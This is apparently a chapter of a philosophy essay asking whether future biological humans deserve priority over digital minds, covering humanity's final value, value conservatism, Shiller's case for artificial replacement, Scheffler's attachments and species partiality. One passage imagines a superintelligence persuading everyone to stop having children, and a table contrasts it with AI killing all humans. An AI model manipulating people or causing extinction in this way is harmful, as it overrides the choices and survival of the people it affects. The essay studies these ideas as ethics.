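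Choosing when to launch a superintelligence creates the same conflict, because waiting longer can make the species safer but means that more present people die before the launch. Anyone who applied a person-affecting principle that counted humanity as another existing beneficiary would have to compare humanity's claim with those of present people, and it is hard to see how they could do so without first deciding what humanity's survival is worth.

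## Humanity as something worth preserving

Many people would pay to keep an old cathedral standing, though they do not think this benefits the cathedral. They think it has *final value*, which is value for its own sake rather than for its usefulness to anyone. Perhaps humanity has final value too. If so, we could have a reason to keep it going even if its end would be bad for nobody and a species has no interests.

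Such a reason would not be person-affecting. Someone who accepts the person-affecting principle could still act on it, but only as an addition to the reasons that come from people's welfare. It appeals to a defender of later humans because it doesn't depend on who they turn out to be. Humanity continues if enough children are born, whichever children our policies cause parents to conceive.

### Why more happy lives are not the reason

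In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that we should want humanity to last because humanity itself has final value. He rejects what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives, on which we should want humanity to last because more happy people will then get to live.

The first answer conflicts with the intuition of neutrality because it treats extra happy lives as worth having in themselves. Broome challenges that intuition with what he calls the greediness objection. Suppose a policy makes a million existing people poorer and also leads to a million extra births. The births are supposed not to matter. But if adding people makes an outcome neither better nor worse, without leaving it exactly as good, then the births may offset the harm, so that the policy as a whole is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Frick discusses this objection but keeps the intuition.

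The Argument from Additional Lives also implies that it doesn't matter how happy lives are spread over time. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if our species lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population and lives of 100 years. That is about 5 billion people in each of 100,000 centuries. If all 500 trillion instead lived in a single century, just as happily, and nobody lived after that, the number of happy lives would be the same, so the argument implies that the two futures are equally good. Hardly anyone who worries about extinction would be indifferent between them.

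Frick's own argument has a simple structure:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. Responding properly to something with final value includes being disposed to keep it in existence.
3. So we have a reason to ensure that humanity survives.

He supports the first step by pointing to what is special about humanity: complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. He supports the second by comparing humanity with cultures, natural wonders and great works of art. If someone claimed to love a cathedral for its own sake but didn't mind whether it burned down, we would doubt the claim.

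Other reasons can defeat Frick's reason for ensuring that humanity survives in a flourishing state. He says this reason would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

### Rhinoceroses and forests

James Lenman had already questioned whether it matters when humanity ends. We may think it good that there are white rhinoceroses without thinking it would be better to have more of them at any one time. If their final value gives us no reason to spread them over more of Africa, it seems strange that it should give us a reason to keep them in existence for more centuries.

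Frick replies that wanting more instances of a thing is only one way to respond to its value. We can also cherish, protect, respect or savour it. Someone who treasures a painting wants it to last but has no wish for a second one. So caring about how long humanity lasts, but not about how many humans live at once, need not be arbitrary.

The reply explains why people who value a thing treat time differently from space, but it may not satisfy someone who asks whether they should. Lenman could say that from a timeless point of view, a painting that lasted 500 years is no less of a painting than one that lasted 1,000. The second step of the argument denies that we should value things from that point of view, and anyone who has tried to save a building or a language will probably agree. But this is a premise about how to value things, and would be hard to prove to someone who didn't already find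 it plausible.

Finneron-Burns thinks the reply confuses humanity with humans. There can be only one humanity, since even people living on separate planets would belong to it, so she takes the remark about not wanting more instances to be about humans. But if valuing humans gives us no reason to create more of them, we could value them perfectly well while humanity died out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

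Her own comparison is with the Great Sphinx of Giza. We can preserve the Sphinx without making more Sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest. To preserve a forest, we don't have to plant a second one, but we do have to make sure that new trees replace the old ones as they die. She argues that the final value of humanity likewise does commit us to creating more humans, and it is unclear how many.

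She is right about what survival requires, but her point seems to clarify the argument more than refute it. If we plant trees to preserve a forest, our reason to plant more runs out once the forest is secure. Similarly, with 8 billion people alive, no couple has much reason to have a child for the sake of humanity. If only a few hundred people were left, each birth could matter a great deal, although no child would be better off for having been born. Creating people for humanity's sake is also compatible with the intuition of neutrality, which concerns what an extra person adds *in itself*.

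The human species needs few people merely to survive. Torres notes that a human population might need as few as 150 people, or as many as 40,000, to have enough genetic diversity to persist. Even 40,000 is one in 200,000 of the people alive today.

### A bias towards what already exists

The second step of the argument resembles a general principle that philosophers now call *value conservatism*. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. He distinguishes valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. The first kind does not depend on anyone's attachments, so it seems to fit a claim about humanity's own value better.

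Suppose a museum destroys a fine statue because it needs the stone for a slightly finer one. Cohen thinks the museum has mistreated the first statue by regarding it as a mere container for beauty, replaceable by a better one. We should care about the statue, not only about how much beauty there is in the world.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, turns this into an exact principle called *existential conservatism*. If an existing thing is valuable for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value. The principle covers things whose value depends on their history or relations, such as a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Because we have only *some* reason to preserve such things, there can still be cases in which we ought to let them go.

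The principle gives a reason to favour the human species over digital minds, which person-affecting views could not. Suppose humanity is worth 100, and a digital civilisation that could exist only by replacing it would be worth 120. Someone who wants as much value as possible would replace humanity. A value conservative has a reason not to, because humanity already exists and the digital civilisation does not.

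The parity argument does not apply here, even though later humans do not exist yet either, because the conservative does not favour them over digital minds on the ground that they exist. The conservative wants to preserve humanity, which can continue only through people who are not yet born. If a cathedral's roof needs 1,000 new tiles, the tiles have no claim to be made, but anyone who wants to keep the cathedral has a reason to make them. Later humans matter to the conservative in the same indirect way, in addition to whatever they matter for their own sakes. Unmade digital minds do not matter in this indirect way, because they are not part of anything that already needs them.

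This preference depends on which came first. If digital minds had come first and built a civilisation with final value, a conservative would have a reason to keep it and none to replace it with humans. If people create a digital civilisation this century, a conservative would then have a reason to preserve that civilisation too.

The principle also counts only against replacing humanity. It gives no reason against creating any number of digital minds that live alongside humans and leave humanity in good condition.

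### Problems for the principle

Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but doubts that this establishes existential conservatism. Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and lose it while acquiring another that is just as valuable for the same reason. You could accept the exchange without treating either dress as a mere means, so we would need a further reason to think that respecting a thing requires keeping it.

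Some of Nebel's other examples suggest that the principle covers too much. A sandcastle can be valuable for its own sake, but we have no reason to preserve it forever. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but we would happily exchange it for a slightly more pleasant one. Humanity seems more like the cathedral than the sandcastle, since nobody made it to be temporary. Still, a defender has to show that humanity is the sort of thing we have reason to preserve, and its final value is not enough to show that.

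The principle also gives us no reason to bring back what we have lost, so it protects humanity only until humanity is replaced. In one of Nebel's examples, we could recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* by destroying a valuable medieval forgery of it. Under existential conservatism, we should keep the forgery. Suppose that digital minds replace humans in 2200, and that in 2300 they could use frozen embryos to restore the human species by dismantling their own civilisation. The principle would favour keeping the digital civilisation, even if replacing humanity had been a mistake.

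Nebel prefers a version on which we have reason to preserve a thing when and because its preservation is good for it. On this version, we have reason to care about the good of certain things, and it is never better for a thing to come into existence than not to. This explains why a replacement cannot make up for a loss. But it would give us reason to preserve humanity only if continuing to exist were good for humanity, which raises again all the doubts about whether a species can be better or worse off.

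The examples also may not support any bias towards existing things. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes in its abstract that someone who just wants the best outcome can explain many such cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. A medieval statue might be worth 10 for its beauty and 5 for its history. Replacing it with a new statue worth 12 would then make things worse, and we would not need a special principle to explain why.

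The two explanations have different implications when the replacement is better even after we count the history. If the new statue would be worth 16, historical significance no longer gives us enough reason to keep the old one, but a conservative bias might. O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that judgements about the usual cases do not favour conservatism over more standard theories of value. O'Brien then constructs a case, Mirrored Histories, that does favour conservatism, but only for people who already share the conservative attitude.

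Humanity's history is long and unlike anything else we know of, so it could count for a good deal on the historical explanation. But digital minds made by humans would also be part of that history, much as a modern wing is part of the history of an old hospital. If only historical significance matters, someone could argue that a civilisation descended from ours would inherit much of it, and that its members' better lives would make up for the rest.

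### How strong is the reason?

If there is a conservative reason to keep humanity, nobody has said how strong it is. A draft of the essay, quoted in Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), leaves open how far we should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book in which the essay later appeared, describes the bias as "non-absolute". The reason could therefore be strong enough to stop us replacing humanity with something twice as good, or so weak that it only breaks ties.

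Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that this gap is a serious problem for any view that adds humanity's own value to the welfare of future people. He compares extinction with a future in which people keep being born forever but are all miserable. Nearly everyone would prefer extinction, at least if the last generation could live out their lives. So humanity's own value can't outweigh unlimited misery, but it has to outweigh something to make any difference.

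He then considers lives that are only just worth living or only just not. Suppose there are 100 future lives, each worth either 1 point or −1, and the survival of humanity is worth 20. If 41 of the lives are good and 59 are bad, their welfare adds up to −18. Adding 20 for humanity gives 2, so survival is better than extinction, even though most people have lives that are not worth living. Fanciullo finds this kind of result implausible.

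We could avoid it by saying that humanity's survival has no value unless total welfare is at least zero. Then 50 good lives and 50 bad ones, together with humanity's value, are worth 20. But if just one of the good lives becomes slightly bad, the welfare total is −2, humanity's value drops to zero, and the future is worth −2. A change of two points in one person's life has lowered the value of the future by 22. Fanciullo regards such cut-offs as arbitrary.

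It would be better to accept the first result. Any value that counts for something must sometimes make up for a loss of welfare, as must the value of art or knowledge. But then a defender of humanity must accept the uncomfortable claim that some people should have bad lives partly so that humanity can continue.

Frick defended the Asymmetry in his doctoral thesis and may wish to combine it with the final value of humanity. Anyone who does so may need that value to be greater. If bad lives are a reason not to go on but good lives are no reason to go on, the 41 good lives do not cancel out any of the bad ones, and humanity's value would have to outweigh 59 points rather than 18. Any realistic future contains some people whose lives are not worth living, and over a million years there could be a great many of them.

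Fanciullo concludes that only the welfare of future lives should explain why extinction is bad. That avoids the conflict, but it doesn't help a defender of humans, because if total welfare is all that counts, the good lives in the computing centre count as much as human ones.

### The case for replacing humanity

Some philosophers think we should welcome replacement. Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, claims that the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues more carefully, starting from a belief most people hold about climate change.

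Most of us think it wrong to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who will be in them. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept the *Future Beneficence Principle*, on which we should make later generations much better off whenever we would lose fairly little by doing so, even if this changes who exists.

The objection that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them seems not to apply when a policy changes who exists. Such a policy harms no particular future person, so a duty not to choose the worse future can only be about overall levels of well-being. It is then hard to see how that duty could differ from a duty to choose the better future.

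Shiller then assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant traits we like. People age, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly, because evolution shaped them to reproduce rather than to be happy. Artificial beings could lack these faults and use fewer resources. Shiller concludes that once we can make beings whose lives are significantly better than ours, we should let the human species end and devote its resources to them.

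Shiller rules out coercion, and nobody would have to die early in the replacement he imagines. Each human generation would be smaller than the last, and artificial companions would keep the last humans from feeling lonely. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves would be a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do, and he allows that people may have a right to choose natural children.

The intuition of neutrality does not answer this argument. If 10 billion successors will exist in any case, and they could be humans at welfare level 60 or artificial beings at 90, the argument is that they should be beings who will live well. This does not require the claim that we should add happy lives.

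Value conservatism can answer Shiller's argument because it does not require the existing thing to be the best one available. Shiller considers whether humans have some value that artificial beings could not replace, such as naturalness or a contribution to the world's diversity, and finds nothing convincing. But a conservative can grant that our successors would have every valuable quality we have, and more of each, and still object that they would not be *humanity*, just as the finer statue would not be the one the museum destroyed. Shiller does not consider this reply, though it is only as strong as the conservative principle.

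Even then, the benefits of replacement could eventually outweigh the reason against it. In the example, each generation of artificial beings would be better off than the humans by a total of 300 billion points. If the reason to keep humanity were worth a fixed 3 trillion points, the benefits would match it after ten generations. Shiller emphasises that the benefits would continue for all later generations. A conservative would have to say that the value of keeping humanity also grows with time, or that we cannot measure it in points of welfare.

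### Could digital minds carry humanity on?

All this assumes that replacing humans would end what we have reason to preserve. But digital minds could have every capacity that Frick lists, and if those capacities were what had final value, the computing centre might preserve them better than we can.

Frick leaves open what counts as the survival of humanity, but he gives a suggestive example in which humans continue as separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that earlier people existed. He says the species would survive, but we would have lost much of what we mean by "humanity". Links between generations therefore seem to matter as well as biology. A community of digital minds who kept human libraries, finished human research and remembered us as their ancestors would have the links that the humans in Frick's example lack.

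It doesn't follow that digital minds would be humanity. A valuable thing is distinct from what makes it valuable. People may value a statue because it is beautiful, but making a second beautiful statue doesn't preserve the first. Similarly, reason and art could explain why humanity is worth preserving without being the thing we should preserve. A defender of biological humans can therefore accept everything on the list and still deny that a digital civilisation would be an adequate substitute.

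But then we need to know what "humanity" means here. Digital minds can't carry on the biological species, but perhaps they can join a civilisation that humans began. If beeches gradually seed themselves among the oaks of a forest and replace them, people who love the forest may feel that it has survived, especially if it keeps its paths, streams and name. They would feel differently if someone felled every oak in a week and planted beeches. Similarly, a slow change in which humans and digital minds shared schools, laws and friendships might continue humanity, while a sudden replacement would not.

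That would considerably weaken the preference for later humans, because it would protect them mainly against abrupt change. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher takes the idea of continuation further, arguing that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful. This is partly because it matters to us that human-like lives continue after we die, and offspring with a mix of human and non-human qualities could help provide them.

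Someone who wants to preserve the human species has to say how much it can change and still be the thing worth preserving. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, ask whether the bias towards existing value gives us a reason not to alter human beings with new technologies. If it does, it protects humans as they are now, and improving later humans would be open to some of the same objections as replacing them with digital minds. If the species can change its nature and still be the same valuable thing, its defender must explain why it can't also change what it is made of.

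Frick's argument supports a preference for future *biological* humans only if we add the premise that what has final value is the human species, or something else that can't exist without human bodies.

### Views on extinction by AI

Because people disagree about what humanity is, they can agree that AI must not cause human extinction and still want different futures. Torres distinguishes the process of *going extinct*, including any suffering and early death, from the later state of *being extinct*. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be terrible if a superintelligence killed us all, but people disagree about whether the state would also matter.

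On *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. Narveson's view is an example, and presentism has the same implication for people alive now. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is a separate loss, because happy lives, knowledge or art would never exist. *Pro-extinctionist views* imply that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or humans do so much damage to the rest of nature. Most people who hold these views still condemn killing.

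To distinguish these views, Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If the arguments are good and nobody suffers, an equivalence theorist has no objection, but a further-loss theorist may still think the outcome is a catastrophe. The table compares this peaceful ending, with happy digital minds added, to a violent one, and divides further-loss views by what they count as the loss.

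| View | AI kills everyone and nothing of value follows | Humans freely stop having children and happy digital minds succeed them |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further loss: total welfare | Very bad, mainly because of the happy lives lost | No loss, and perhaps a gain |
| Further loss: final value of humanity | Very bad, because of the deaths and the end of humanity | A loss, unless the digital minds continue humanity |
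| Pro-extinctionist | A terrible process, followed by a better state | Better than humanity continuing, if the digital minds do not cause the same troubles |

Only the third row can give us a reason to object to the peaceful replacement. Several of the other losses that Torres lists are good reasons to fear an empty universe, but not to want biological humans in it. For example, our great projects, such as a complete science of the universe, would remain unfinished, and the universe might lose its only moral agents. Digital minds could finish the projects, and they could be moral agents too.

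The labels also depend on the meaning of "human". If the word includes artificial descendants, as it does for Ord, someone who hopes that digital minds will take over does not favour human extinction. Torres suggests that some supporters of maximising welfare count as pro-extinctionists if the word covers only our species. Shiller uses this narrower meaning and openly recommends extinction.

### How much room does humanity need?

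Someone who accepts that humanity has final value still has to decide how much of the world to keep for humans. Shiller suggests as a compromise that, if preserving a species has value, we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities and use nearly everything else for artificial beings. He doubts that a larger number would preserve anything more.

A token number of humans might satisfy existential conservatism if only the species itself were valuable. It would not satisfy Frick unless those humans flourished, and the capacities he values probably need a population larger than a few villages. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people and supports universities, orchestras and a remarkable literature, but it imports medicines, machines and most of its science. If humanity had to provide all this for itself, it might need 10 million people, or 100 million.

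Small populations are also easier to destroy. One epidemic or hostile neighbour could wipe out a community of 40,000, so a reason to preserve humanity is also a reason to keep a wide margin of safety, and perhaps to let humans live in several places and control some resources of their own. These reasons for a larger population would weaken as the risk to humanity fell.

Even so, 10 million people are only about an eighth of one per cent of the number alive today. In the dam example, the final value of humanity would be a reason not to let the computing centre take so much power that human life became precarious or stunted. But once the country had secured a flourishing human community, it could send all the remaining power to digital minds. The argument does not entitle later humans to half of the electricity or any other particular share, or require that they live as well as possible.

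Humanity's final value requires greater sacrifices when its survival is at stake. It is a reason to delay launching a superintelligence beyond the date that is best for present people, even if none of them gains from the extra safety. But we can't tell how much longer to wait without knowing how much humanity's survival is worth compared with the lives of those who would die in the meantime.

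## What living people's attachments and loyalties add

Presentism does not count humanity's final value, but people alive now may be better off if humanity continues. Many want descendants, and many have spent their lives on work that will achieve little unless somebody continues it. A presentist could therefore have a reason to protect the species without giving later humans any claim of their own.

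### Why present people want successors

Samuel Scheffler made the best-known case for this idea in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). In one of his thought experiments, you will live a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In another, everyone has become infertile, so humanity will die out without anyone dying early. Scheffler expects that much of what we do would then seem pointless to us. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would have little reason to carry on if the cure were a century away. Even art and scholarship might matter less to us, because we think of them as part of a history that will continue.

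A presentist seemed to have little reason to regret the infertility virus described earlier, apart from people's grief and disappointed wishes. If Scheffler is right, these harms to living people include the loss of much of what makes a life worth living.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, thinks this loss gives us our most powerful reason to prolong the existence of the species. He also reports a similar explanation from Lenman, who compares a last generation to a couple who had planned to have children and discover that they can't. The couple may be comfortable, but they have lost one of their dearest hopes.

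Scheffler later distinguished four kinds of reasons to care about future generations: reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity. According to the summary of his lecture in the University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), these reasons all depend on our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value. Cohen's conservatism can give anyone a reason to keep a valuable thing, whereas Scheffler's reasons apply to the people who are attached to it. You might agree that every antique rug in a shop is valuable, but you have a special reason to look after a rug that has been in your family for generations.

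Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's later book on the subject, objected to giving reasons of interest much weight if they are reasons of self-interest. Quadrillions of people might get the chance to live, and it seemed to her somewhat "grotesque" to care about this because it makes us feel better as we hang out the laundry. A presentist can't fully share the objection, since presentism gives these possible people no weight. But it does show that Scheffler's reasons of interest protect later humans for our sake, and so only as far as we need them.

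### How far ahead the interest reaches

Handfield has a simple model of what one generation gains from the next. He divides everyone who will ever live into *n* generations that do not overlap. The well-being of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

Here *p*ᵢ stands for private goods, which the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for shared goods, which it gains when later generations take part in its projects. For example, we gain a shared good if our descendants keep up the just institutions we built. Shared goods can also be negative, for instance if our descendants wreck those institutions and disgrace us.

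Suppose present people have private goods worth 50 points each. The next four generations would add shared goods worth 10, 6, 3 and 1, and later generations would add nothing. The last row supposes that digital minds carry on our projects, that this is worth only 80 per cent as much to us as having humans do it, and that their work makes our lives 5 points better.

| Who comes after present people | Private goods | Shared goods | Total |
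|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Two human generations | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Four human generations | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Four thousand human generations | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Digital minds only | 55 | 16 | 71 |

Present people lose a great deal if nobody comes after them, but they don't care whether humanity lasts for four more generations or four thousand. Frick uses this point to argue against basing the case for humanity's survival on our own interests, which weaken as the future gets more distant. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, it would threaten his projects much more than Plato's.

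Scheffler sometimes hints that our projects need an endless line of successors. Handfield thinks Scheffler can do without this claim, and it would not support favouring the human species anyway. The universe will not stay habitable forever, so if our projects did need an endless line, that need could never be met, and no generation would have anything more to lose if humanity ended.

Perhaps our interest extends further into the future through the people we love. If our grandchildren were the last generation, they would suffer the loss that Scheffler describes, and we would mind that for their sake. But this concern also weakens with distance. Suppose each generation cares half as much about the next one's well-being as about its own, a quarter as much about the one after that, and so on. Our children losing 20 points of well-being would then matter to us as much as losing 10 ourselves, while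 the same loss to people ten generations away would matter as much as losing about a fiftieth of a point.

Attachments that extend only a few generations ahead might still be enough in ordinary times. Each generation wants the next few to exist, and those generations in turn want the next few after them, so the species could go on indefinitely without anyone caring about the distant future. Handfield points out that nobody has a complaint against delaying extinction. The delay benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, and those who become last instead would never have existed without it. But this arrangement fails when one generation makes a choice that later ones can't reverse. If present people signed an unbreakable contract to hand all the world's farmland to digital minds in 400 years, they would lose almost nothing that they care about.

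The interest can also favour survival when survival would be bad. If the next generation would live in agony but finish our projects, *p* would be very low for them and our *s* would rise. We would then have a selfish reason to create them, although it would be better if they never lived. Handfield thinks our descendants will almost certainly face this choice if the species lasts long enough, since the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and no other refuge will last forever. He warns that they may be too attached to their own projects to see that it is time to stop. The same selfish reason could lead us to create suffering digital minds, if they were good at carrying on our work.

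### Making the last generation content

In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make people infertile but so happy that they would not mind having no children. He asked whether it would be wrong for everyone to take it and become the last generation, and whether it would have been wrong for people in the Stone Age to do so.

The drug relieves a last generation's unhappiness without saving the species. If present people have an interest in having successors only because they would be miserable without them, a presentist should welcome the drug. Digital minds could help develop it, or be such good company that nobody needed it.

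Scheffler's defenders can reply that our projects may fail even if we feel fine about it. Handfield notes that what matters on Scheffler's account may be having a future, not merely believing in one. A medical researcher who took the drug and felt fine about the end of cancer research would still have failed at her life's work. This reply is convincing for people who keep their old aims. But suppose the drug also gave everyone new aims they could achieve before they died, such as mastering an instrument or restoring a garden. They would then have no unfinished projects to lose, so we would have to say that the change of aims was itself bad for them. That may be true of some people, but it is hard to believe that loving gardening is always worse for someone than loving medical research.

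People who dislike the idea of everyone taking the drug may be thinking of the happy people who will never live, or of humanity as something worth keeping. Most are probably not thinking of the takers. This is especially clear in the Stone Age version. It bothers us that all of later history would be missing, but hunters who lived 20,000 years ago had no projects that depended on Shakespeare or antibiotics.

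### The wishes Bostrom left out

Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence counts years of life and their quality. In the 2026 forum discussion, a reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said his paper does discuss concern for one's children, and that this concern is a reason for a later launch if other things are equal. But people may also want their parents to live long and happy lives, which is a reason for an earlier launch. For those who want to live in a world they understand, he suggested that AI could help by explaining things better, since most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. The wish that the world should not end would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk,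 which he admitted he had "lamely" left for possible future work.

So the model leaves out the wish that bears most directly on the species. Including it could change the result a lot, since a modest concern for the future lengthened the best wait from months to years in the recalculation described earlier.

Another reader said that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy until they died. Governments plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on amenities for the current population, and often leave later generations with large debts. A third participant pointed to falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

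People may care about humanity's future, as they may care about distant famines, without being willing to give up much for it. Birth rates are also poor evidence of how much they care, since a couple can have one child and still hope that humanity lasts for a million years. But a presentist who relies on people's actual wishes has to accept those wishes however strong or weak they are, and would have to give up protecting the species if people stopped caring about it.

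### Heirs who are not human

In Handfield's model, it matters whether later people carry on our culture, but not whether they belong to our species. He says that cultural achievements by an unrelated alien species in a remote part of the universe would do nothing for us, because we need continuity between our achievements and later ones. He treats cultural and biological extinction as the same only because he assumes that no other species will take over our culture, and says that if we had to distinguish them, we should worry mainly about cultural extinction.

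That assumption would not hold for digital minds. If they studied our science, argued about our philosophy and staged our plays, they could supply shared goods much as human descendants would. Handfield suggests that a more sophisticated version of the model could weight shared goods by how closely the generations are related. The table uses a weight of 80 per cent, so present people lose 4 points of shared goods if their successors are digital instead of human. A modest improvement in their own lives makes up for that loss.

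Some attachments are harder to transfer to digital minds. A woman who wants grandchildren would not have that wish fulfilled by a digital mind that continues her research. The wish for children is therefore the best reason of this kind for preferring later humans to digital minds. But it applies only to people who have the wish, and it usually extends only a generation or two. It also gives no reason to object if the grandchildren later choose digital companions over children of their own.

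### Finishing what humanity has started

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to explain the feeling that extinction would be bad because humanity is not done yet. Knutzen says that because Scheffler wants us to preserve a way of life, culture might as well stand still from each generation's point of view. Knutzen thinks that some projects also have goals, and that getting closer to them is valuable. Science can make progress towards its goal, a systematic understanding of nature, whereas art probably has no overall goal of this kind. It may be good for art to continue, but it makes no sense to ask whether anyone will complete it.

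Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they win if their team does. This gives present people a share in what later people achieve. Knutzen warns against making too much of this, because it would be narcissistic to care about the future of science mainly for the sake of one's own small contribution. We can simply hope that somebody will find out how common intelligent life is in the universe.

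Knutzen's account doesn't depend on future people being better off. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural progress or last a shorter time and reach its full potential, with the same average welfare in both cases. The longer future would contain more total welfare, but Knutzen thinks the shorter one would be more meaningful, and that this gives us at least some reason to choose it.

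Knutzen writes about human beings carrying the baton, but says it doesn't matter which ones do. Knutzen also gives no reason why they have to be human. Digital scientists who learned from human ones and took over their unsolved problems would be good candidates to carry it next. If they were better scientists, the concern for progress would even be a reason to prefer them. A century in which they completed physics could be more meaningful, in Knutzen's sense, than a million years of human life in which physics made no progress.

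Another difficulty with using this account to protect humans is that once a project is finished, it no longer gives us a reason to keep humanity going. Knutzen accepts that this reason against extinction would disappear if humanity ever had no valuable goals left to pursue. The sooner digital minds completed our great projects, the sooner we would lose it. Handfield even considers whether it could be better for humanity to stop after its peak, and quotes Thomas Hurka, who says that many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights.

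### Debts to people who have died

Kaczmarek and Beard argued in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that even if everyone agreed to let humanity end, we would still wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and shortens his own life by ten years. After the transplant, Jeff drinks heavily and dies within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the donation.

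The argument helps necessitarians because our choices affect who will live in the future but not who lived in the past. The soldiers and nurses of 1940 lived whatever we decide about digital minds, so if the dead can have complaints, necessitarians can count theirs. Presentists can't, because the dead do not exist at the time of the choice.

Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). One of her objections is that we can't betray people's trust without having made an agreement with them. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will pay for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead, she thinks they have not betrayed your trust. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray it, but may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They think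 the strength of such an obligation depends partly on how much we would have to sacrifice and how much more worthwhile we could make our benefactors' sacrifice. They also hold that we cannot owe our benefactors a greater sacrifice than they made for us.

She also objected that the argument assumes future people benefit from being created. Kaczmarek and Beard accept this, but they don't say that we owe those people their existence. The benefit matters because it makes earlier people's sacrifices more worthwhile. They add that many of us are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war, even though we would not have been born if the war had happened. This gratitude is hard to explain if existing is not good for us.

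Digital minds could make past sacrifices worthwhile, even though many of the people who made those sacrifices presumably imagined human descendants. Kaczmarek and Beard say that the neighbours' mistake is to disregard the reasons that the gift created, rather than to act against the giver's wishes. Our duty is to get as much value as possible from what people gave up. A good digital life benefits the one who lives it as much as a good human life does, so digital minds could help us fulfil this duty. If the same resources supported far more digital minds than humans, we might owe it to our ancestors to create them.

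A defender of humans could argue that wishes matter, as they do when we carry out a will. If trustees spend a donation meant for a school on an excellent hospital, they wrong the donor. This argument would give later humans an advantage wherever people made sacrifices specifically for them. But our ancestors also made sacrifices for particular nations and religions, often at the expense of others, and we don't feel bound to keep all of those going. We would have to decide which of their wishes deserve respect, and the wish for biological descendants would need its own defence.

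### Taking our own side

The attachments discussed so far are mostly to children, culture and unfinished work, and digital minds could satisfy many of them. Species partiality favours humans more directly, by giving them extra weight because they are human, whatever else they do for us.

Bernard Williams defended something like this in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought that "she's a human being" can be a complete reason to help someone, without a theory about human intelligence or the importance of humans to the universe. In his best-known example, benevolent and fair-minded aliens arrive on Earth and conclude that things would go better without us. If some humans were persuaded and offered to help the aliens, Williams thought the proper question to ask them would be which side they are on.

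Shulman and Bostrom cite Williams for the idea that communities or species may privilege their own members over outsiders who are equally deserving and have equal moral status. They observe that states already do this, as when a rich country spends much more on its own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would gain more from the money. They also mention an argument by Nicholas Agar that humans have a reason, as humans, to oppose creating beings with stronger claims than their own.

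But they warn that people have used similar ideas to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, and that we should ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Williams thought that favouring humans differs from racism, because racists have usually felt the need to invent claims, such as that the people they mistreat are less intelligent or less sensitive, while people who help someone because she is human do not rely on such claims.

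This may not give much comfort. A racist who stopped making false claims and said only that he preferred his own race would be no more respectable. Williams gave another argument for treating species differently in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Between human groups, he said, it is already a prejudice to suppose that one side decides how to treat the other. But humans do decide how to treat other animals, because the animals cannot take part in the decision. Digital minds could take part, since they could read Williams's essay and object to it, and this puts them closer to the human victims of prejudice than to animals.

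Someone can be partial without believing that outsiders matter less in themselves. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, says that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. A human could favour humans in the same way and accept that digital minds may favour one another. This position is better than supremacism, but it still needs a relationship that can justify the favouritism, as marriage does.

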